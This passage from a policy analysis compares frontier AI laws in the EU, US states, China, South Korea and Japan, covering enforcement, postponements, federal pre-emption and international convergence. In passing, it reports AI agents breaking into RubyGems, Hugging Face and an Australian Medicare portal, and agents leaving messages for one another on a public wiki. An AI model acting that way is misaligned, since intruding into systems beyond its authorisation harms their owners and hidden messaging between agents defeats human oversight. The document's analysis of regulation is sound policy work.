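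Deception and public nuisance claims are much older than SB 53. They may also suit this case better, since state officials had concluded that the breach did not meet the act's threshold for a reportable incident. A deception case can bring larger penalties too, because California's general laws on deceptive business practices allow up to $2,500 per violation and courts can count each misled customer separately. At the maximum, 400 customers are enough to reach SB 53's $1 million ceiling.

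SB 53 could still help the state indirectly, because it requires OpenAI to publish a framework and risk summaries, which a prosecutor can compare with what the company did.

States without a frontier AI law can also use their general powers. In a multistate letter of 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) criticized OpenAI for failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated. By the end of September, the Federal Trade Commission was also stepping up an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. These general powers work mainly after something has gone wrong, so they are much less useful against a company that quietly skips a test.

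### Finding a breach when the developer holds the evidence

Most of the evidence of a breach is on the developer's own computers. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarizes, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other signatories argue that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify what companies claim about computing power and test results.

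Suppose a company's framework promises that outside experts will test each model for a month, but the company ends one test after a week and publishes a summary saying that the model passed. Readers of the summary can't tell that the test was cut short. An employee or one of the experts could report it. The AI Office has opened separate channels for whistleblowers, complaints and businesses that build products on a developer's model. From 2028, an auditor in Illinois could find the shortened test in the company's records. California's attorney general could subpoena the same records, but would first need a reason to look.

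Incidents come to light more easily because they usually have a victim, but they can still take months to emerge. Researchers revealed on 11 September that OpenAI's agents had attacked the software platform RubyGems in May. In a separate case, OpenAI publicly confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz to leave messages for one another. Two days later, the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report.

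Regnier would not say when that report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the AI Act's requirement to report "without undue delay", or whether the Commission is overlooking a late report. The Commission could publish the date without revealing anything sensitive.

The first cases will therefore probably concern incidents with victims and documents missing from a website, even if skipped tests are more dangerous. Random inspections would help deter developers from skipping tests. If the AI Office inspected one model in 20, and an inspection always uncovered a skipped test, the developer in the earlier example would face an average cost of up to $30 million for saving $10 million. A small office could carry out this many inspections. California would need the power to inspect and much larger fines to have the same effect.

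### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

Governments can also remove or postpone a duty before anyone enforces it. President Trump revoked Biden's reporting order in a day, and New York's lawmakers removed the RAISE Act's ban on unreasonably risky models before it took effect. EU lawmakers have postponed some of the AI Act's duties, but not those for frontier models.

The Digital Omnibus on AI is a 2026 regulation that amends the AI Act. It mainly concerns high-risk AI systems, which are products for sensitive purposes, such as software that screens job applicants. The AI Act regulates these separately from the general-purpose models that may run inside them. The Omnibus came into force on 27 July, six days before many of the high-risk duties would have begun. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* gives the new dates:

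| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems for listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change |
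| Enforcement of the duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | No change |

The EU has delayed its AI rules for hiring software but not for the models behind ChatGPT or Claude. The Omnibus also added a ban, starting in December 2026, on AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent.

The recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) state that technical standards for high-risk systems were late and that member states had been slow to set up their authorities. Companies would have had to comply without the detailed instructions they had expected. When a law depends on unfinished standards, its opponents have a good reason to ask for more time. Developers of general-purpose models already had a code of practice and a single regulator, the Commission. This probably helped protect the model rules, because companies could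 not argue as easily that they lacked guidance on how to comply.

Postponing a deadline, even for a good reason, may make companies less willing to prepare for the next one. A company that spent money to be ready by August 2026 was no better off than one that had waited.

The Omnibus also made the AI Office responsible for supervising most AI products whose maker also built the underlying model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The recitals call for adequate resources, including enough permanent staff, but do not provide funding. According to Politis, the posts that the Commission has advertised are contract positions. If the new work takes staff away from frontier models, the model rules could weaken in practice even though the Omnibus did not change their text.

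### Federal attempts to override state laws

In the United States, the main threat to the state laws is pre-emption, in which Congress overrides state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the ban that July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried again through the annual defense bill at the end of the year, but failed.

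President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that called for a single national policy on AI. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money. The order also directed federal agencies to consider standards that might displace state rules, and the president's advisers to draft a pre-emption bill for Congress.

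An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and this one has not removed any of the three frontier AI laws. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act later that month, and Illinois passed a stricter law the following summer. In their Carnegie Endowment report of November 2026, Singer and colleagues were still advising California on how to put SB 53 into effect. The order may have had indirect effects, such as discouraging other states from passing similar laws, but these are hard to measure.

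Congress now looks less likely to pre-empt state laws. Uuk reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centers. The three main proposals for regulating frontier AI would also leave stronger state laws in place. A future deal could still replace the state laws with a federal one, and the states would then lose their public frameworks unless the federal law required them.

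The courts are harder to predict. One argument against SB 53 is that California is in effect regulating the whole country, because developers release the same model everywhere. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 2023, when it upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs that applied to pork from other states. SB 53 applies to covered developers wherever they are based, so it does not favor Californian companies.

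The free-speech argument may be more serious. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and moderate content such as hate speech. A developer could argue that a compulsory safety framework also forces it to state opinions on contested questions. California could answer that a framework describes the company's own safety practices, and courts usually allow the government to require factual information about a product. This answer seems strong for test results and incident reports but weaker for a company's judgment about which risks are catastrophic.

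### Whether binding duties have changed companies' behavior

There is some evidence that binding duties have changed what companies publish, but much less that they have made models safer. Eight Seoul signatories missed the voluntary deadline for publishing a safety framework, while five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. The timing suggests that the laws influenced this, although companies also had commercial reasons to publish and their models were becoming more capable.

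Companies' record on reporting incidents is more mixed. EU officials told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission about their agents' intrusions before the public knew (Foo (2026)). Australia has no law like the AI Act, and OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government about the breach of the country's Medicare portal. This difference is consistent with the idea that a legal duty makes companies report sooner. But OpenAI filed no formal report in the EU about RubyGems, so a legal duty does not guarantee a report, especially when a company can dispute whether the duty applies.

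SB 53 and Article 55 both applied when OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems in May and Hugging Face in July, but they did not prevent the attacks. The Commission could not yet fine anyone then, and California's law left the design of the test environment to OpenAI. The attacks are therefore better evidence about weakly enforced duties than about binding duties in general.

China's filing rule is the clearest case of a rule changing companies' behavior, because a company cannot legally launch a popular chatbot without complying. But the rule mostly concerns what chatbots write, so it does not show how companies would respond to a similar rule on severe risks.

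Better evidence may soon come from South Korea, where the grace period for fines ends in January 2027 at the earliest. If companies there submit much fuller risk assessments after it ends, the threat of a fine will probably be part of the reason, even though the fine is tiny.

Researchers could also repeat Wang and colleagues' scoring of the White House signatories, few of which had published safety evaluations for severe risks by the end of 2024. SB 53 now requires some of these companies to publish summaries of such assessments but does not cover the others. If publication rose only among the covered companies, that would be much stronger evidence of the law's effect than the timing of a few new documents.

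## Judging whether countries are converging

Governments have addressed many of the same AI risks, some through binding law and others through guidance or agreements. Whether this counts as convergence depends on which aspects of the rules are compared, because two sets of rules may match in one respect and conflict in another.

### Vocabulary, procedures, scope and force

Comparing four features of national rules separately helps in judging whether countries are converging. Vocabulary means the terms governments use, such as "loss of control". Procedures are the steps a developer must take, such as assessing a model before release. Scope is the range of developers, models and harms a rule covers. Legal force is what a developer risks by refusing to comply.

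Governments can easily agree on vocabulary without changing what developers must do. For example, after President Trump and President Xi Jinping of China met in Washington in September 2026, the White House said they had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

Countries can also require the same procedures but differ in which models they cover and how heavily they penalize violations. The EU and South Korea both require developers of very powerful models to assess and reduce risks. But only the EU's rule covers a model trained with 5×10^25 operations, and for a developer with $20 billion in turnover, the EU's maximum fine is about 30,000 times South Korea's. A survey that only counted countries with a duty to assess risk would miss these differences.

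### Nine frameworks from the United States, the EU and industry

CSIS compared nine frameworks as they stood in June 2026. Six were US state bills. Only three of these have become law, in California (SB 53), New York and Illinois. Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, and the Michigan and Massachusetts bills were still pending. The other three were the safety chapter of the EU code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal that Anthropic wrote for legislators.

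All nine documents call on developers to write a safety framework, publish it in some form, and assess and reduce their models' risks. All except Anthropic's proposal include security measures, and all except the New York law and the Seoul commitments mention whistleblower protection.

According to CSIS, American and EU rules agree on how to govern a model but differ on which models and kinds of harm to cover. CSIS used estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, to count the models each threshold would cover in May 2026. Three were above the American threshold of 10^26 operations, and about 15 more were between that and the EU's 10^25, so the EU's heaviest duties apply to about six times as many models. These outside estimates can be far off, but the errors would have to be very large to close the gap. The EU also covers more kinds of harm.

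Even on procedures, the rules agree less than they seem to, because two of the four shared procedures are similar mostly in name. The EU code does not require companies to publish a full framework, and the state laws, unlike the AI Act, create no separate duty to reduce risk.

Four of the nine frameworks are also linked. New York and Illinois modeled their laws on California's SB 53, and the Massachusetts bill has adopted the same test for coverage. CSIS itself suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect" on the bills that followed. If those four count as one, the sample shrinks to six, none from China, South Korea or Japan, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether the world's rules are converging.

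### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

The other large comparison, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, covers almost entirely different places. Josephine Schwab and four colleagues studied the EU and 19 countries and territories, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. By their definition, none of the twenty hosts a frontier developer. France is included because they estimate that Mistral's models fall below 10^26 operations.

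Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, the researchers searched laws, guidance, national strategies and bills for provisions in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models or checking claims about them, prohibiting uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. A language model helped find and classify many of the passages, and a researcher checked each one against the original. Outside experts then reviewed the results for every jurisdiction. When a full search found nothing, the researchers recorded that as a finding, so a gap in the data means that, as far as they could tell, the jurisdiction had no such provision.

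The paper identifies 382 relevant provisions in 101 documents. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas, if the EU law that applies in Germany is counted for Germany. That figure comes from the paper's main table; its conclusion gives fifteen. Only 85 provisions, or 22%, were in binding law. The EU and Brazil accounted for 44 of those, and ten jurisdictions had no binding provisions of their own.

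Evaluation has the widest gap between the number of provisions and the number that are binding. Of 136 provisions on evaluating models or checking claims, six were binding. According to the abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but Article 30 of South Korea's act is listed in the detailed findings as one that applies to companies that build models. It is safer to conclude that at most one such duty exists outside the EU.

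Even the vocabulary varies more than international statements suggest. Fewer than half of the 101 documents define the kind of AI they cover. Of the definitions they give, 27 are for "generative AI" and only eight are for "general-purpose AI". Most of the documents with definitions are guidance and strategies. Only five of the 20 binding documents define the AI they cover, although companies most need to know whether a rule applies to them when they could be fined for breaking it.

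Schwab and colleagues deliberately left out the United States and China. They also excluded companies' voluntary pledges, court rulings, and rules on defense and national security. Their four categories come partly from the AI Act, so the EU was likely to score well, as they acknowledge.

The 22% figure is also based on the legal form of rules, so it can understate the pressure on companies. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignored the central bank's guidance on AI would risk its license. Neither kind of guidance counts as binding law in the data.

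### Adding China to the comparison

Neither study covers Chinese rules, a serious omission for any claim about international convergence. The table below adds China and compares four sets of rules with the EU's.

| Compared with the EU | US states | South Korea | Japan | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Similar, but "catastrophic" instead of "systemic" risk | Partly similar | Similar, through the Hiroshima code | Similar in guidance on severe risks, but not in the filing rules |
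| Procedures | Similar on frameworks and incident reports; no separate duty to reduce risk | Similar on assessing and reducing risk; no public framework | Mostly left to guidelines | Assessment before launch, followed by a filing |
| Scope | Fewer models and fewer harms | Fewer models | Broader and less precise | Public services, and mainly what they write |
| Legal force | Binding, with much smaller fines | Binding, with tiny fines | No penalty | Binding; no launch without a filing number |

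China's rules are the closest to the EU's in legal force but the furthest from them in scope. Japan, by contrast, shares the EU's vocabulary but imposes no penalties. South Korea's rules cover fewer models than the compute figure alone suggests, because its decree applies only to models that are also state of the art and meet a test of how severe their effects could be.

The widest agreement is that someone should assess a powerful model before the public can use it. The EU and China require this by law, and the US and UK governments have arranged it through agreements with companies. But China's assessment mainly concerns content, while the American and British tests concentrate on severe risks.

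### Did other governments copy the EU?

One explanation for the overlap is the "Brussels effect", law professor Anu Bradford's term for the spread of EU rules to other markets. Governments sometimes copy the rules, and companies sometimes apply them everywhere because running two systems would cost too much.

The timing does not fit well with the idea that California copied the EU's AI Act. CSIS reports that EU negotiators used the earlier compute threshold in President Biden's executive order as a benchmark, and California later adopted Biden's number rather than the EU's. If California's legislators had copied the AI Act, their law would probably also include the Act's wider list of harms or its power to designate smaller models.

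Schwab and colleagues found that other jurisdictions adopted the EU AI Act's category of high-risk systems, but that none adopted its category of general-purpose models by name. Chilean experts told them that Chile's AI bill closely followed the act, but the bill has been before the legislature since 2024 and has little support.

*Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), a commentary from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, offers a different reason for the similarity. It argues that the EU's AI Act and a draft US federal bill from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, both follow the usual pattern of product-safety law. Each identifies the product and who is responsible for it, and requires a check before sale and reports when something goes wrong. Two legislatures could arrive at that pattern without copying each other. However, the pattern fits the EU's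 rules for high-risk systems better than its rules for models, and the commentary concedes that general-purpose AI does not fit the pattern.

It is less certain that companies will voluntarily apply EU rules in other countries. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, as some companies did with the EU's data protection law. Schwab and colleagues describe an opposing view from a researcher named Christoph, who argues that AI developers can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork. Complying with the data law, by contrast, meant rebuilding the systems that stored people's information, so it made little sense to keep a weaker version for other countries.

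The evidence so far supports Christoph on paperwork. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework just for California, and OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach, although California officials said their law did not require a report. But some duties affect the model itself, and if the EU code leads a company to strengthen a safeguard, American customers will probably get it too, because maintaining two versions of a frontier model would be expensive.

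### Shared experts, company practice and common incidents

CSIS prefers to explain the overlap by the people involved. Yoshua Bengio publicly supported SB 1047 and, shortly after the veto, began chairing one of the groups that drafted the EU code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was vice-chair of another and co-wrote the California report that led to SB 53. Many of the same companies and nonprofits commented on both texts.

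This network includes people in China but has had little influence on Chinese law. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio and colleagues had an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and organizations, including China. Its writing group included Bommasani and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, which helped write the Chinese model framework with "red lines". That framework closely resembles Western ones, unlike China's filing rules, which regulators wrote largely outside this network.

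Much of SB 53's content also came from companies, since the law mostly required what the leading developers were already doing and left out what they had opposed in SB 1047. CSIS cites a 2025 University of Oxford study that found the companies' frameworks largely agreed with the EU code's safety measures.

Company practice cannot explain everything in the laws. The White House and Seoul pledges did not include incident reporting, yet the EU and all three states now require it. Industry groups opposed the EU's rule on outside evaluators, but the EU kept it with exemptions. Lawmakers seem to have taken some of these ideas from older areas of regulation. For example, SB 1047's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is common in data breach rules.

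The remaining explanation is that governments reacted separately to the same events. Several government actions in 2023 followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022, including China's measures, the White House commitments and the EU's work on general-purpose models. But China and the Western governments responded to the same product with very different rules. This suggests shared events influence when governments act, while the experts and companies they consult have more influence on the content of the rules.

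Each explanation makes a different prediction, and some of these are already possible to check:

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the EU | Distinctive EU choices appear in later laws elsewhere | Weak for model rules; stronger for high-risk systems |
| Shared experts | The greatest overlap where the same people gave advice, even on points companies dislike | Fits the EU and California, and the contrast within China |
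| Company practice | Laws keep what leading developers do and drop what they oppose | Fits most of SB 53; fits incident reporting and Illinois's audits poorly |
| Common incidents | Similar changes soon after an event, even in places with little contact | Fits the timing in 2023, but not the content |

Shared experts and company practice together best explain the similarities between the EU's rules and those of the American states. Their effects are hard to separate because experts and companies often attended the same meetings. Successive drafts, lobbying records and interviews with the drafters would show who proposed each clause and whether legislators had an EU text in front of them at the time.

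Future laws could also help show which explanation is right. Leading companies have weakened their pledges to pause development, so if laws mainly follow company practice, new ones should continue to leave release decisions to developers. The three main proposals in Congress would instead let the government block dangerous models, so passing any of them would count against that explanation. The Hugging Face breach can help test the last explanation. If countries with few common advisers all start requiring reports of near misses within a year or two, the breach is the most likely reason.

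### What would make the overlap an international norm

Similar rules do not necessarily amount to an international norm. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink (1998) define a norm as a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity. In their account, a few people and organizations first promote a norm. When enough states accept it, it reaches a tipping point and spreads quickly to others, and eventually governments take it for granted.

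A norm rarely reaches its tipping point before about a third of states have accepted it. Some states are also critical because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. A norm on frontier AI needs the United States and China, just as a ban on landmines needs the countries that make them.

Under the stricter test in international law, a practice becomes customary law if it is widespread and consistent and states follow it because they believe the law requires it. Customary law can bind states that never signed a treaty. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1969 that the states following the practice should include those whose interests the rule specially affects.

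The overlap in AI rules clearly fails the legal test. Only 29 countries (the EU's 27 members, China and South Korea) have binding rules for companies that build or offer general-purpose models, while a third of the UN's 193 members would be about 64. China's rules also mostly concern different harms. The US federal government has disclaimed any licensing requirement, and nothing suggests that other governments think international law obliges them to regulate developers.

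Finnemore and Sikkink's account allows for a more mixed answer, because a state can accept a norm without passing a law. The practices that AI developers have promised are also at different stages:

- **Assessing powerful models before release** has the widest support, including in some form from the United States and China, although they disagree about what to assess.
- **Publishing a safety framework** is close to standard among leading Western developers and is law in three US states. China and South Korea do not require it.
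- **Telling governments about serious incidents** is at an early stage, with conflicting definitions and many countries that have no rule.
- **Withholding a model that is too dangerous** has lost ground since Seoul, both in American legislation and in companies' own policies. The EU code is the main exception.

One sign of a norm is that those who break it feel they must justify themselves. OpenAI apologized for how it told Australia about the breach of the country's Medicare portal, even though Australia has no law like the AI Act. This is slight evidence, from one company, that developers are beginning to accept a duty to warn the governments their models affect.

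### From Seoul to New Delhi

The international AI summits are a natural place to look for evidence that a norm is spreading among states. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration recognizing severe risks from frontier AI. At Seoul in May 2024, the EU and 27 countries, but not China, signed a statement agreeing to work on common thresholds for such risks before the next summit.

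The thresholds were never set. At the February 2025 summit in Paris, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. India hosted the next summit, in February 2026. CSIS notes that the organizers dropped "safety" from the summits' names, calling the Paris meeting the AI Action Summit and the Indian one the AI Impact Summit, and that attention shifted toward investment, national sovereignty and adoption.

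More countries took part as the summit statements committed them to less on severe risks. Finnemore and Sikkink's account would predict the opposite for a norm that had reached its tipping point. Domestic law on these risks expanded over the same period, as California, New York and Illinois all passed their laws after the Paris summit or prepared them while the summits were moving on to other subjects. Governments still acted without an international agreement, but its absence left each to choose its own thresholds.

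### The G7, the UN and the Council of Europe

According to Schwab and colleagues, the G7's Hiroshima code of 2023 was the first multilateral document to define its scope by how advanced an AI system is. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions they cover belong to the wider group of countries that support the Hiroshima process. The process has spread vocabulary and a voluntary reporting scheme, but no government has agreed through it to impose a specific duty on developers.

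The UN includes almost every country, so its statements have broad backing but little detail. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI without a vote. In August 2025 it created a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI governance. The resolution does not bind governments, and neither the panel nor the dialogue can give orders to developers. They could still help set a norm by giving countries a common account of the risks, as the UN's climate panel has done for global warming.

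The Council of Europe's convention is the only binding treaty on AI, but Schwab and colleagues excluded it from their data because it covers AI systems in general. Eight of the jurisdictions they studied negotiated or signed it, but none took on a duty aimed at general-purpose models by doing so. The eleven countries outside the Council of Europe that helped negotiate it did not include China or any African country.

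### Attempts at agreement in late 2026

The United States and China have taken the most notable recent step. They held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the Washington summit later that month, they agreed to create a channel to communicate about AI incidents and to hold another dialogue in November. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that both governments confirmed this.

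The agreement covers communication between governments and imposes no rules on developers. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. But on 17 November, before the next talks, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

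Although the channel's terms are modest, it could lead the two governments to adopt similar reporting rules without negotiating a treaty. To use it, officials must decide which incidents are serious enough to mention, and they cannot warn about incidents that developers have not reported to them. For now, neither government requires developers to report losing control of a model as such, though some US states do if the harm is severe enough.

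The EU wants a broader agreement. In September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for pacing the development of frontier models (Euronews, *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026). After the US elections in November, the EU renewed its push for a global pact. According to Uuk's summary of a *Financial Times* report, Henna Virkkunen said the EU was pursuing the issue through the G7, the G20 and the UN because incidents like the Hugging Face breach often cross borders. Brussels has so far failed to persuade Trump, according to the same report.

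European leaders are in no great hurry. They held their first detailed discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November, and much of it concerned investment and competitiveness. António Costa, who chairs their meetings, stressed international cooperation on governance and said they would return to the subject in February 2027, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026).

The United States has its own plan for cooperation, mainly on supply chains. It wants to turn Pax Silica, an alliance on the materials and chips that AI needs, into a wider economic security pact. EU countries objected to vague definitions, to the word "superintelligence" and to possible limits on their freedom to regulate (Euronews, *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance*, 2026). Trump and Xi had accepted much the same word two months earlier. The United States was thus closer to China than to the EU on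 vocabulary, although American state laws have much more in common with the EU's rules than with China's.

Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and a group of nonprofits and researchers has urged EU leaders to support it. The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators but cannot impose binding rules on them. A similar body for AI could help countries agree on definitions and compare incidents, and the United States might accept it more readily than a treaty.

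### Whether smaller states' rules matter

The policy researcher Anton Leicht doubts that countries without a frontier AI developer can do much to constrain developers elsewhere. As Schwab and colleagues present his argument, the EU's delays and fragile enforcement show how hard this is even for a large market. He also argues that international agreements cannot bind a US government that sees control of AI as a strategic necessity, and that EU technology rules can no longer spread largely unnoticed, as earlier ones did. Leicht concludes that countries without a frontier developer should concentrate on how people and companies use AI within their borders.

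Leicht's argument about the EU needs some correction, since the recent delays did not affect the duties for general-purpose models. But the EU has not yet fined a developer or restricted a model, so his doubts about enforcement remain reasonable. They apply even more to a country like Peru or Kenya, because a developer could do without that country's whole market.

Schwab and colleagues reply that most of these countries already do what Leicht recommends. Most of the countries' provisions concern the use of AI by banks, courts, online platforms and government departments. Such rules can still put pressure on developers, because a bank that must show its regulator how a model behaves will ask the developer for evidence. If several large economies asked for the same evidence, developers would have a commercial reason to produce it for everyone.

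This answer seems good for disclosure but weaker for the most dangerous risks. A bank has good reason to ask whether a model gives customers accurate advice, but very little reason to ask whether it could help a stranger make a biological weapon. A severe failure could also harm people in a country where nobody had bought the model.

Governments could close part of that gap themselves. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's can act on what it finds. Without a treaty, a country could, for instance, bar its departments from buying a model that its institute had found unsafe or had not been allowed to test. A developer might give up one small government's business to avoid such a test, but it would be much less willing to give up Japan's, India's and the United Kingdom's at once.
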